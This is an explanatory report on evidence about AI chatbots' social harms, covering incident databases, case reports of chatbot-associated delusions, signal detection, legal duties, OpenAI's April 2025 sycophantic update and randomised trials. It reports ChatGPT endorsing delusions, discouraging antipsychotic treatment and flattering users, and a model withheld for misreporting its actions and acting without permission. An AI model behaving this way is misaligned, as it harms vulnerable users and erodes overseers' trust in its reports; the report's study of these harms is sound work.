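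The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and almost entirely automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the summary and checks whether the monitor already has an entry for the same event. About 1,000 AI-related events enter this process each day. The overview gives two different daily averages for the number of incidents and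 hazards identified, about 10 and about 30.

On 5 December 2026, the live page of the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, listed about 19,660 entries. The page describes *AIM* as an "automated media discourse monitor", which is fair, since many of the entries describe no harm by an AI system. That week's entries included an investor's warning about human extinction and two separate hazards for what appears to be the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. *AIM* also counted a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, even though bank staff and police stopped it before the victim lost any money.

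Both databases depend on news coverage because little else is public. Companies rarely publish the complaints they receive, and medical records are confidential. The AI Incident Database also accepts regulators' notices and company disclosures, but only if they have been published. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so it is poorly suited to harms that become clear over months.

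The count also depends on what editors choose to look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Many came from Kosovo, because reports of manipulated election videos had prompted him to search the local press and work backwards. Eleven of the 148 concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks, and several of those dated from 2024 or early 2025. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of frequency. The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks which are gaining or losing attention. A theme can lose attention because the harm has become rarer or because the press has lost interest in it.

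### Chatbots and delusions

Reports of delusions among chatbot users show how this kind of evidence develops. A delusion is a fixed false belief and one of the main symptoms of psychosis, a serious loss of contact with reality. Newspapers often write of "AI psychosis", but the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that this is not a formal diagnosis. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre prefers "AI-associated psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. His term is better because it does not assume that AI caused the psychosis.

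In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, chatbot users and especially their relatives then began writing to him. Rolling Stone, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal published accounts of such cases between May and August 2025. Press accounts can be vivid. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* opens with a woman in Los Angeles who goes to the beach to meet a fellow writer for a date, but he never appears. But journalists seldom have a full medical history, and people described as previously healthy may have had risk factors that nobody looked for.

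Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published one of the first clinical accounts. The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but no history of psychosis. After sleeping very little while on call, she asked ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot told her that it could never replace him. As she kept questioning it through a second sleepless night, it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him. Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

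The patient's delusions returned three months later, after she had gone back to ChatGPT. Drug-safety specialists suspect a drug more strongly if a symptom disappears when a patient stops taking it (a "dechallenge") and returns when the patient starts again (a "rechallenge"). But this patient had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted a prescription stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. Pierre and colleagues add that the second episode arose largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which by then ran on a newer model. They conclude from her logs that the chatbot helped her first delusions to form, but they accept that in some cases its role may be "more coincidental than causal".

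*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on an even more detailed record, a ChatGPT transcript provided by the patient, a man in his thirties in England. The conversation began after he had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and continued until he was waiting in an emergency department for doctors to detain him. He had slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT told him to get some sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and presented his state as a spiritual awakening that others might mistake for mania.

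Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness. The narrower claim that the chatbot led him to refuse treatment looks easier to support. The transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and he cited its advice when he refused the medication. But he refused olanzapine again weeks later, after he had agreed to restrictions on his chatbot use, so he might have refused it the first time even without ChatGPT's advice.

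Other cases differ in whether the illness or the chatbot use came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already psychotic and in treatment when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. His illness may have driven the chatbot use, although the chatbot could still have made recovery harder. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages going back three months before her admission, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Her chatbot use came first, but she also arrived with a fever and a week of cold symptoms and insomnia, so her doctors had to investigate physical causes.

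### What case histories can and cannot establish

The transcripts in these reports leave little doubt that a widely used chatbot has endorsed delusional beliefs during a user's acute illness and has contradicted medical advice. The reports also suggest a plausible sequence in which a sleepless or otherwise vulnerable person voices an odd idea, the chatbot elaborates on it, and the person grows more certain and stops listening to family and doctors. This evidence is enough reason for psychiatrists to start asking patients about chatbots and for companies to test how their models respond to someone who is manic.

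Case histories cannot show how often this happens, because doctors write up cases that are unusual and well documented, and patients have to consent. Estimating prevalence also requires knowing how many people used chatbots in the same way and stayed well, which even a thousand published reports would not show. Pierre and colleagues expect that prevalence estimates should become possible as more cases emerge, but more cases alone will not be enough.

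Incident reports, complaints and case histories cannot show what would have happened if the person had not used a chatbot. Some chatbot users will inevitably develop psychosis by coincidence. If 25 in every 100,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users developed a psychotic disorder each year, which is close to common estimates for the general population, there would be 225,000 new cases a year among them even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of those people would have talked to it about their beliefs shortly before they became ill. Doctors in Australia and Germany could warn about thalidomide in 1961 after seeing relatively few cases because the limb defects it caused in babies were otherwise extremely rare. Delusions are far more common, so coincidence is harder to rule out.

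Larger collections of cases help only if someone assembles them systematically. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists 35 "reported instances", but case 21 is an expert commentary and case 22 is a review of other research. In January 2026, more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to The New York Times, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* in Becker's Behavioral Health. One forensic psychiatrist said chatbots had intensified delusions in two of about 30 people she had evaluated for violent felony charges. Those cases are striking, but people facing such charges are a highly unusual group.

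In the most systematic collection, Østergaard and colleagues in Denmark searched more than 10 million clinical notes on 53,974 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two assessors judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use, including 11 patients with delusions. For 32 patients, the notes described apparently constructive uses, such as understanding symptoms or relieving loneliness, which an incident database would not record.

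The Danish figure of 38 patients out of 53,974 (0.07%) matches OpenAI's estimate of the weekly share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania only by coincidence. OpenAI classified conversations, while the Danish figure depends on whether a clinician heard about a patient's chatbot use and wrote it down. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, which also states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship.

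The OECD's monitor omits that caveat. Its automatically written entry on the Danish study, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), classifies the study as an incident on the grounds that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The entry mentions the 54,000 patients but not the 38. A policymaker who relied on it would think the finding was much stronger than the researchers reported.

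### How drug regulators find signals in voluntary reports

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete, voluntary reports for decades. A doctor or patient who suspects that a medicine has caused a problem can report it without proof. The regulator then looks for "signals", which are drugs and symptoms that are reported together more often than expected and deserve investigation.

The proportional reporting ratio, a common measure, compares the share of reports about one product that mention a symptom with the corresponding share for all other products. A made-up set of chatbot complaints shows how it works.

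| | Reports that mention delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other systems | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Delusions appear in 30 of the 200 reports about System A (0.15) and in 40 of the 1,000 reports about other systems (0.04). The ratio is 0.15 / 0.04 = 3.75. Under a widely used rule, a result counts as a signal if at least three reports about the system mention the problem, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, is at least 4. This example meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared of about 37, so a regulator would have good reason to investigate System A.

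The result means that a report about System A is 3.75 times as likely to mention delusions as a report about another system. It does not measure how likely a user is to develop them, because the calculation does not include the number of users. Suppose System A has 100 million users and the other systems have 50 million between them. System A would then have 0.3 delusion reports per million users and the others would have 0.8, so System A would have the lower reported rate despite the ratio of 3.75. These figures are not incidence rates either, because nobody knows what fraction of cases people report.

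Publicity can change the ratio without any change in the product. If a newspaper runs a story about System A and delusions, and 30 more people report old experiences, the count becomes 60 of 230 and the ratio rises to about 6.5. Attention to another problem can hide a signal. If System A raises its prices and draws 400 billing complaints, delusions will appear in 30 of 600 reports and the ratio will fall to 1.25. Publicity probably affected the Danish study too. Mentions of potentially harmful chatbot use rose over time, and Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*.

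A further difficulty is that a chatbot, unlike a medicine, can change from one month to the next while keeping the same name. Responses also differ between models. When Shah and Morrin's patient later gave the same prompt to a different language model, the reply suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional. A useful report would therefore need to include the model, the date and, ideally, the conversation.

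No public body collects chatbot reports on anything like this scale. Psychiatric Times (2025) complained that nobody was systematically monitoring chatbot harms. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners at the US standards institute's workshops also asked for guidance on incident monitoring. Calculating the ratio from the AI Incident Database would not solve the problem, because the result would partly reflect what the database's editors had been reading.

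Most complaints probably go to the companies. Complaints about a ChatGPT update in April 2025, for instance, reached OpenAI within days. But a company may not have the staff to review everything it receives. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

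Lawsuits and official investigations can bring out more of this information. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety in June 2026. Florida had sued the company earlier that month after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions. Courts can order a company to hand over conversations and internal emails that no outside researcher could obtain. However, lawyers choose cases with serious injuries and sympathetic plaintiffs, and a complaint contains one side's allegations.

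### Harm without an incident

A system can cause diffuse harm, affecting many people slightly, without producing an event that anyone could report. Suppose two million people each spend 20 minutes less a week with friends because they talk to a chatbot instead. Together they lose about 667,000 hours with friends every week. None of them has suffered an injury, and few would notice the change or connect it to the chatbot.

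McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, admit that the database's definition of an incident is "eventy". Reports that did not fit the definition had accumulated in the editors' queue, so they created a separate category of "issues" for risks that have not yet led to a recorded event. Under the current guide, a study that finds a pattern or statistical disparity without identifiable events is also an issue. The guide does not treat scale as a substitute for harm, so it is not an incident if thousands of people cannot use a chatbot for an afternoon.

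These rules are sensible for an archive of events, but they make large effects hard to see. The database includes a report that Discord's moderation system wrongly banned more than 8,000 users, because each ban was an identifiable decision, but it would not include 8,000 people becoming slightly lonelier. Only five of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 fell under employment, pricing and other economic harms, although AI may affect far more people through their jobs than through deepfake scams.

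People may also be unable to tell that a system has harmed them. The patients whose needs an American hospital algorithm underestimated could not compare their scores with other people's, so none of them could have reported the bias. Detecting such harms calls for surveys, experiments and population data rather than better reporting forms.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The law increasingly requires companies to monitor their systems and report incidents, but most of the duties concern serious, identifiable harm.

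| Rule | Main duty | Status in December 2026 | Social effects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime | Postponed in practice to December 2027 or August 2028 | Only those that bear on compliance with the Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Postponed in practice to the same dates | Serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights |
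| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Track and report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | In force, though signing the code is voluntary | Serious harm to individuals, including mental harm, and large-scale manipulation |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents involving frontier models | In force since January 2026 | Almost none |
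| California's SB 243 | Follow a suicide-prevention protocol for companion chatbots and report crisis referrals | Protocol in force since January 2026, annual reports from July 2027 | Suicide and self-harm |

Articles 72 and 73 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Until those rules apply, the two articles will cover very little. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 72 will mainly require companies to check that a system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 73 sets a general deadline of 15 days for reporting a serious incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Ordinary chatbots are usually not high-risk systems, so neither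 article would cover most of the cases described above.

The rules for general-purpose models come closer. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this. The EU's code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, asks them to monitor their models after release and to report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health within 15 days if they have reason to suspect that the model led to it. A chatbot-related psychosis could qualify. But the company has to judge whether its model led to the psychosis, which Shah and Morrin could not do even with a full transcript and the patient in front of them. The company's report also goes to regulators, not the public.

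California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from catastrophic risks. The law defines catastrophic risks by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A thousand separate suicides linked to a chatbot would not meet this threshold, because they would not be a single incident.

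SB 243 deals with social effects most directly, but its reporting duty is narrow. From 1 July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their protocols. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the operator had become better at detecting distress. The office would need to know the number of users and the accuracy of the detection system to tell which.

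None of these laws requires a company to find out whether its users are becoming lonelier or more dependent. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest, because from January 2027 it will require OpenAI to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks. The assessment can cover diffuse harm because it is required even if no incident has occurred.

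## Product tests on live users and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Incident reports lack a comparison group. A company that runs a chatbot can create one by giving a new version to some users and leaving the rest with the old one. Technology companies routinely use these comparisons, called A/B tests, to decide which changes to keep. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update partly because it had done well in an A/B test. The update flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it four days later.

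### What an A/B test establishes

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to version A or version B, records the same measures for both groups and compares the results. Because assignment is random, confounders should be about equally common in both groups if the groups are large.

Suppose each group has 10,000 users, and 50% of those with version A return the next day, compared with 52% of those with version B. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, so the company can be fairly sure that version B brings people back more often. Companies can rarely attribute a change in behavior to a particular version using logs and surveys alone.

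But the test establishes an effect only on the chosen measure and only for as long as it runs. It can't show whether people return because the answers are useful or because they have come to depend on them. It is also poor at detecting rare harms. If version B raised the share of users with signs of psychosis from 0.07% to 0.10%, the company would expect about 7 such users in one group and 10 in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the company would have to think to measure signs of psychosis and include about 148,000 users in each group.

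### Why approval and well-being can diverge

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran an experiment that resembles an A/B test with extra measures. They asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. One version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the other was less sycophantic. People who used the sycophantic version rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

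A company that recorded only the ratings and the willingness to return would have chosen the sycophantic version. The same divergence may exist in ordinary use, since Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential. However, Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation, so they don't know who went on to apologise. They also compared two chatbots with each other, so the study doesn't show whether either was worse than no chatbot.

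People do not always prefer more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Some consulted a chatbot about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, and others consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

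The two results are compatible if people like roughly the amount of flattery that chatbots already provide. The subject probably matters too, because someone describing a quarrel may want support more than someone choosing investments does. A company therefore has to measure sycophancy separately from user approval, because it can't assume that approval will either reward sycophancy or prevent it.

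### How OpenAI built and tested the update

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trained the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. During training, the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each beneficial-looking on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

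User approval therefore helped to train the updated model and was then one of the main measures in its A/B test, so the test was a poor check on whether the training had made the model too eager to please.

OpenAI also ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a release, but they concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it.

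Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. Engineers made many candidate versions of the April 2025 update, and OpenAI ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

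The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off because it prolonged conversations too much and praised users extravagantly. HH had good test results, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back because of some testers' impressions. OpenAI released it, and a week later called this "the wrong call".

### Four days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes another user who told ChatGPT they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking so clearly.

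By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The complaints revealed a problem that the A/B test had missed, perhaps partly because people who complain explain what is wrong. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how ChatGPT users identify sycophancy. Some compare its replies with those of other chatbots or earlier versions, and some pretend to be a different person to see whether the answer changes. A thumbs-down does not record any of these observations. But the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they do not show that most people disliked HH.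 Even if the average user liked it, as the A/B test suggested, it would still have been dangerous for someone in the early stages of mania.

The company and the reporters differ on several points.

| Question | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| What was the earliest warning? | Testers' sense that the model was slightly off | Strange emails from users in March |
| Did staff identify sycophancy before the release? | Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style | Three employees said the Model Behavior team had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss it |
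| What caused it? | Probably several changes in combination, including the new reward signal | Too much weight on exchanges that users had liked |
| What replaced the update? | An earlier version with more balanced replies | A version from late March, known as GG, that was also too sycophantic |

The disagreement about what staff knew matters most. If testers were already discussing sycophancy by name, OpenAI knew what to measure and released the update without measuring it, whereas a dislike of the tone would have given it only a vague warning. Both accounts could be true, since staff may have raised the problem on Slack without recording it in the formal test results. In its brief, Georgetown Law asks for the internal documents and the name of whoever approved the release, which would help settle what staff knew.

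The rollback may also not have fully fixed the problem, because the version OpenAI restored, GG, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The withdrawn update was live for only four days, so it cannot explain crises that developed over weeks or months.

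### The warnings that came first

According to the reporters, the first warning came before anyone had tested HH. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not yet for psychological distress. OpenAI therefore knew that such conversations were happening but had no estimate of how common they were.

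That month, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published their study, which found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. OpenAI's safety researchers used the study to suggest break reminders, but some employees thought it was too small and weakly designed. The safety researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and OpenAI did not introduce the reminders until 4 August, more than four months after the study appeared.

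OpenAI could have answered the objection with an A/B test, showing the reminders to half of the people in very long sessions and later asking both groups about their sleep and how much time they spent with friends. The choice of measure would have been crucial, because a reminder to stop using ChatGPT might well look like a failure if the company counted only return visits.

People at OpenAI were already concerned about vulnerable users in 2020. That year, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought it risky to let Replika, a companion app, use the technology. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do as they wished. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, so such warnings were sometimes heeded.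 But Krueger told the reporters that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

### What a better test might have shown

The simplest improvement would have been to count sycophantic replies in both groups of the April test. This would have measured only the model's output, but it could have exposed the problem before the wider release. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

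To learn about well-being, OpenAI would have had to ask people in both groups about their lives outside ChatGPT. It might have found that users of HH were more certain they were right in arguments, as in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Or it might have found no difference, because HH differed less from its predecessor than the experiment's two chatbots differed from each other.

A longer test could have shown whether people tired of the flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But return visits would be hard to interpret even after three months. They might fall because people found the praise annoying, or rise because some could no longer make a decision without asking ChatGPT.

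Long tests are also hard to run when companies release new versions quickly. HH came out about a month after GG, so a three-month comparison of the two would have ended long after OpenAI wanted to replace both. A company could keep a small group on an old version for longer, but this would be hard to justify if early results suggested that one version was harming people.

### Whether staff judgement should block a release

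The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule testers' "vibe checks". OpenAI largely agreed and promised to block releases on the basis of qualitative signals even when the A/B results looked good. The argument for this is strong in the April case, because the testers had noticed something that none of the metrics was designed to capture.

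However, hindsight can make the testers' judgment look more reliable than it was. It is not obvious how strong a feeling that a model is "slightly off" should be before anyone acts on it, and another group of testers might not share it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its staff have disliked versions that turned out well. Neither account mentions any objection to GG, so the same kind of check may have missed a milder form of the problem.

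Specialists can also be wrong about how people will respond to a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results of their experiment, and 82.3% expected AI advice to push people further in the direction they already leaned. But conversations with the ordinary, fairly sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. This is a reason not to treat a tester's fears about social impact as established. It does not discredit vibe checks, because it is easier to recognise flattery in a reply than to predict its effect on someone's decisions.

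It would be sensible to pause a release after a serious objection until someone has tested the specific complaint. OpenAI could have tested the Model Behavior team's concern about excessive praise within days by counting sycophantic replies. A false alarm would have delayed the release of HH only briefly, while releasing a flawed model could affect ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 500 million a week at the time.

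### What OpenAI has changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, as possible grounds for blocking a release. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In July, Georgetown Law's brief noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify its fixes.

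There is some evidence that tests on live users now measure sycophancy, which the April test did not. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists results for GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, found GPT-5 in ChatGPT less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The audit also compared API tests of GPT-5 from August and October 2025 and found that its behaviour had reversed, so a good result at release may not last. GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, and was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o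 model*).

In October 2025, OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance. It reported that the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 out of 1 and the October version scored 0.976. OpenAI had earlier described GPT-5 as a meaningful improvement in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. That may still be true, because the test does not represent ordinary conversations and GPT-4o may have been worse. But without the test, outsiders had little way of knowing how much GPT-5 could still improve.

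OpenAI's commercial incentives have changed less. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company is improving how it measures long-term usefulness but still watches whether people return, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

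OpenAI has since held back a model because of its behaviour, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without permission. The board's safety committee can also intervene, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

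It is less clear how much weight social effects carry in these decisions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that September, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. None of the overview's seven main points mentions sycophancy or emotional reliance. OpenAI may have tested for both, but it did not list the results among the most important things to know about the launch.

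## Randomised trials of AI use

Researchers can study how AI use affects loneliness, dependence or political opinions by randomly assigning people to groups, as companies do in A/B tests, and asking them about their lives as well as recording what they do in the product.

### How random assignment supplies a comparison

Suppose Y(1) is how lonely a person would be after a month with a chatbot, and Y(0) is how lonely the same person would be after a month without it. The chatbot's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because the person lives through only one of the two months. But if researchers assign the chatbot at random, the people who go without it will on average resemble those who get it. The average loneliness of the group without the chatbot therefore estimates how lonely the chatbot group would have been without it, and the difference between the two groups'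 averages estimates the average effect.

That average may not match the effect on any individual user. If a chatbot made one user in ten 9 points lonelier and the other nine 1 point less lonely, the average would be zero. The estimate also applies only to people like those who took part. Zhao and colleagues, who tested the effects of giving up AI assistants, admitted only people willing to do so for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who couldn't face a fortnight without ChatGPT, and the effect on them might have been quite different.

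### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab study

The study that some OpenAI employees dismissed as small and weakly designed appeared in March 2025 as two papers. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the trial and adds an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use.

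For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use a specially created ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned two things:

- **Mode.** Some accounts offered only text. Others offered a voice with either an engaging personality or a neutral, professional one.
- **Topic.** Some participants received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received a practical one, such as learning to budget, or could talk about anything they liked.

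The trial combined three modes with three topics to make nine conditions. Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive or otherwise unhealthy). Only 981 people finished, about 109 per condition.

In the revised abstract on MIT's website, Fang and colleagues report that they detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. The first announcement, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), instead associated voice modes with better well-being with brief use and worse outcomes with prolonged daily use.

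The earlier analysis compared voice with text while holding constant the time people spent with the chatbot. That is risky because the assigned mode may affect how much time they spend. If an engaging voice kept people talking longer, and the extra talking made them lonelier, comparing people who spent equal time would hide the harm. There was some reason to worry, since the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. The revised conclusion is therefore easier to trust.

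The trial doesn't rule out an effect of the conditions. With about 327 people in each mode, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's starting scores. It could easily have missed an effect half that size.

The trial also lacked a group that used no chatbot, which Phang and colleagues say they would add if they ran it again. On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the month, but without that group the trial cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change. The season, the experience of taking part, or the loss of more than 60% of the recruits could have contributed.

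### What the platform data added

For the other part of the study, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. It focused on Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, and compared a random sample of the feature's users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. OpenAI also received 4,076 replies to a survey.

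Most people rarely showed such cues. Even among about 6,000 power users, the majority triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few triggered them in more than half. People who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey tended to trigger the classifiers more often. An average over all users would miss this small group, as would a trial that included few such people.

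In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when they randomly assigned people to use voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more of these cues. They infer that people who want emotional contact choose voice. An analyst with only the conversation logs might have concluded instead that talking aloud makes people emotional.

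### Time spent was not assigned

The trial's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes. They reported less social contact, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. But the researchers set only a minimum of five minutes a day, and participants chose whether to use it for longer. The link between time and loneliness is therefore only a correlation, even though the researchers assigned voices and topics at random. OpenAI described these links as "not causal" in its announcement.

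The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in social contact was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. People who had less social contact at the start also tended to use ChatGPT more, with a correlation of −0.09. Fang and colleagues adjusted for these starting differences and still found that heavier users ended the month with less social contact. However, adjusting for starting scores cannot correct for events during the month. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and seen fewer people, even if neither caused the other.

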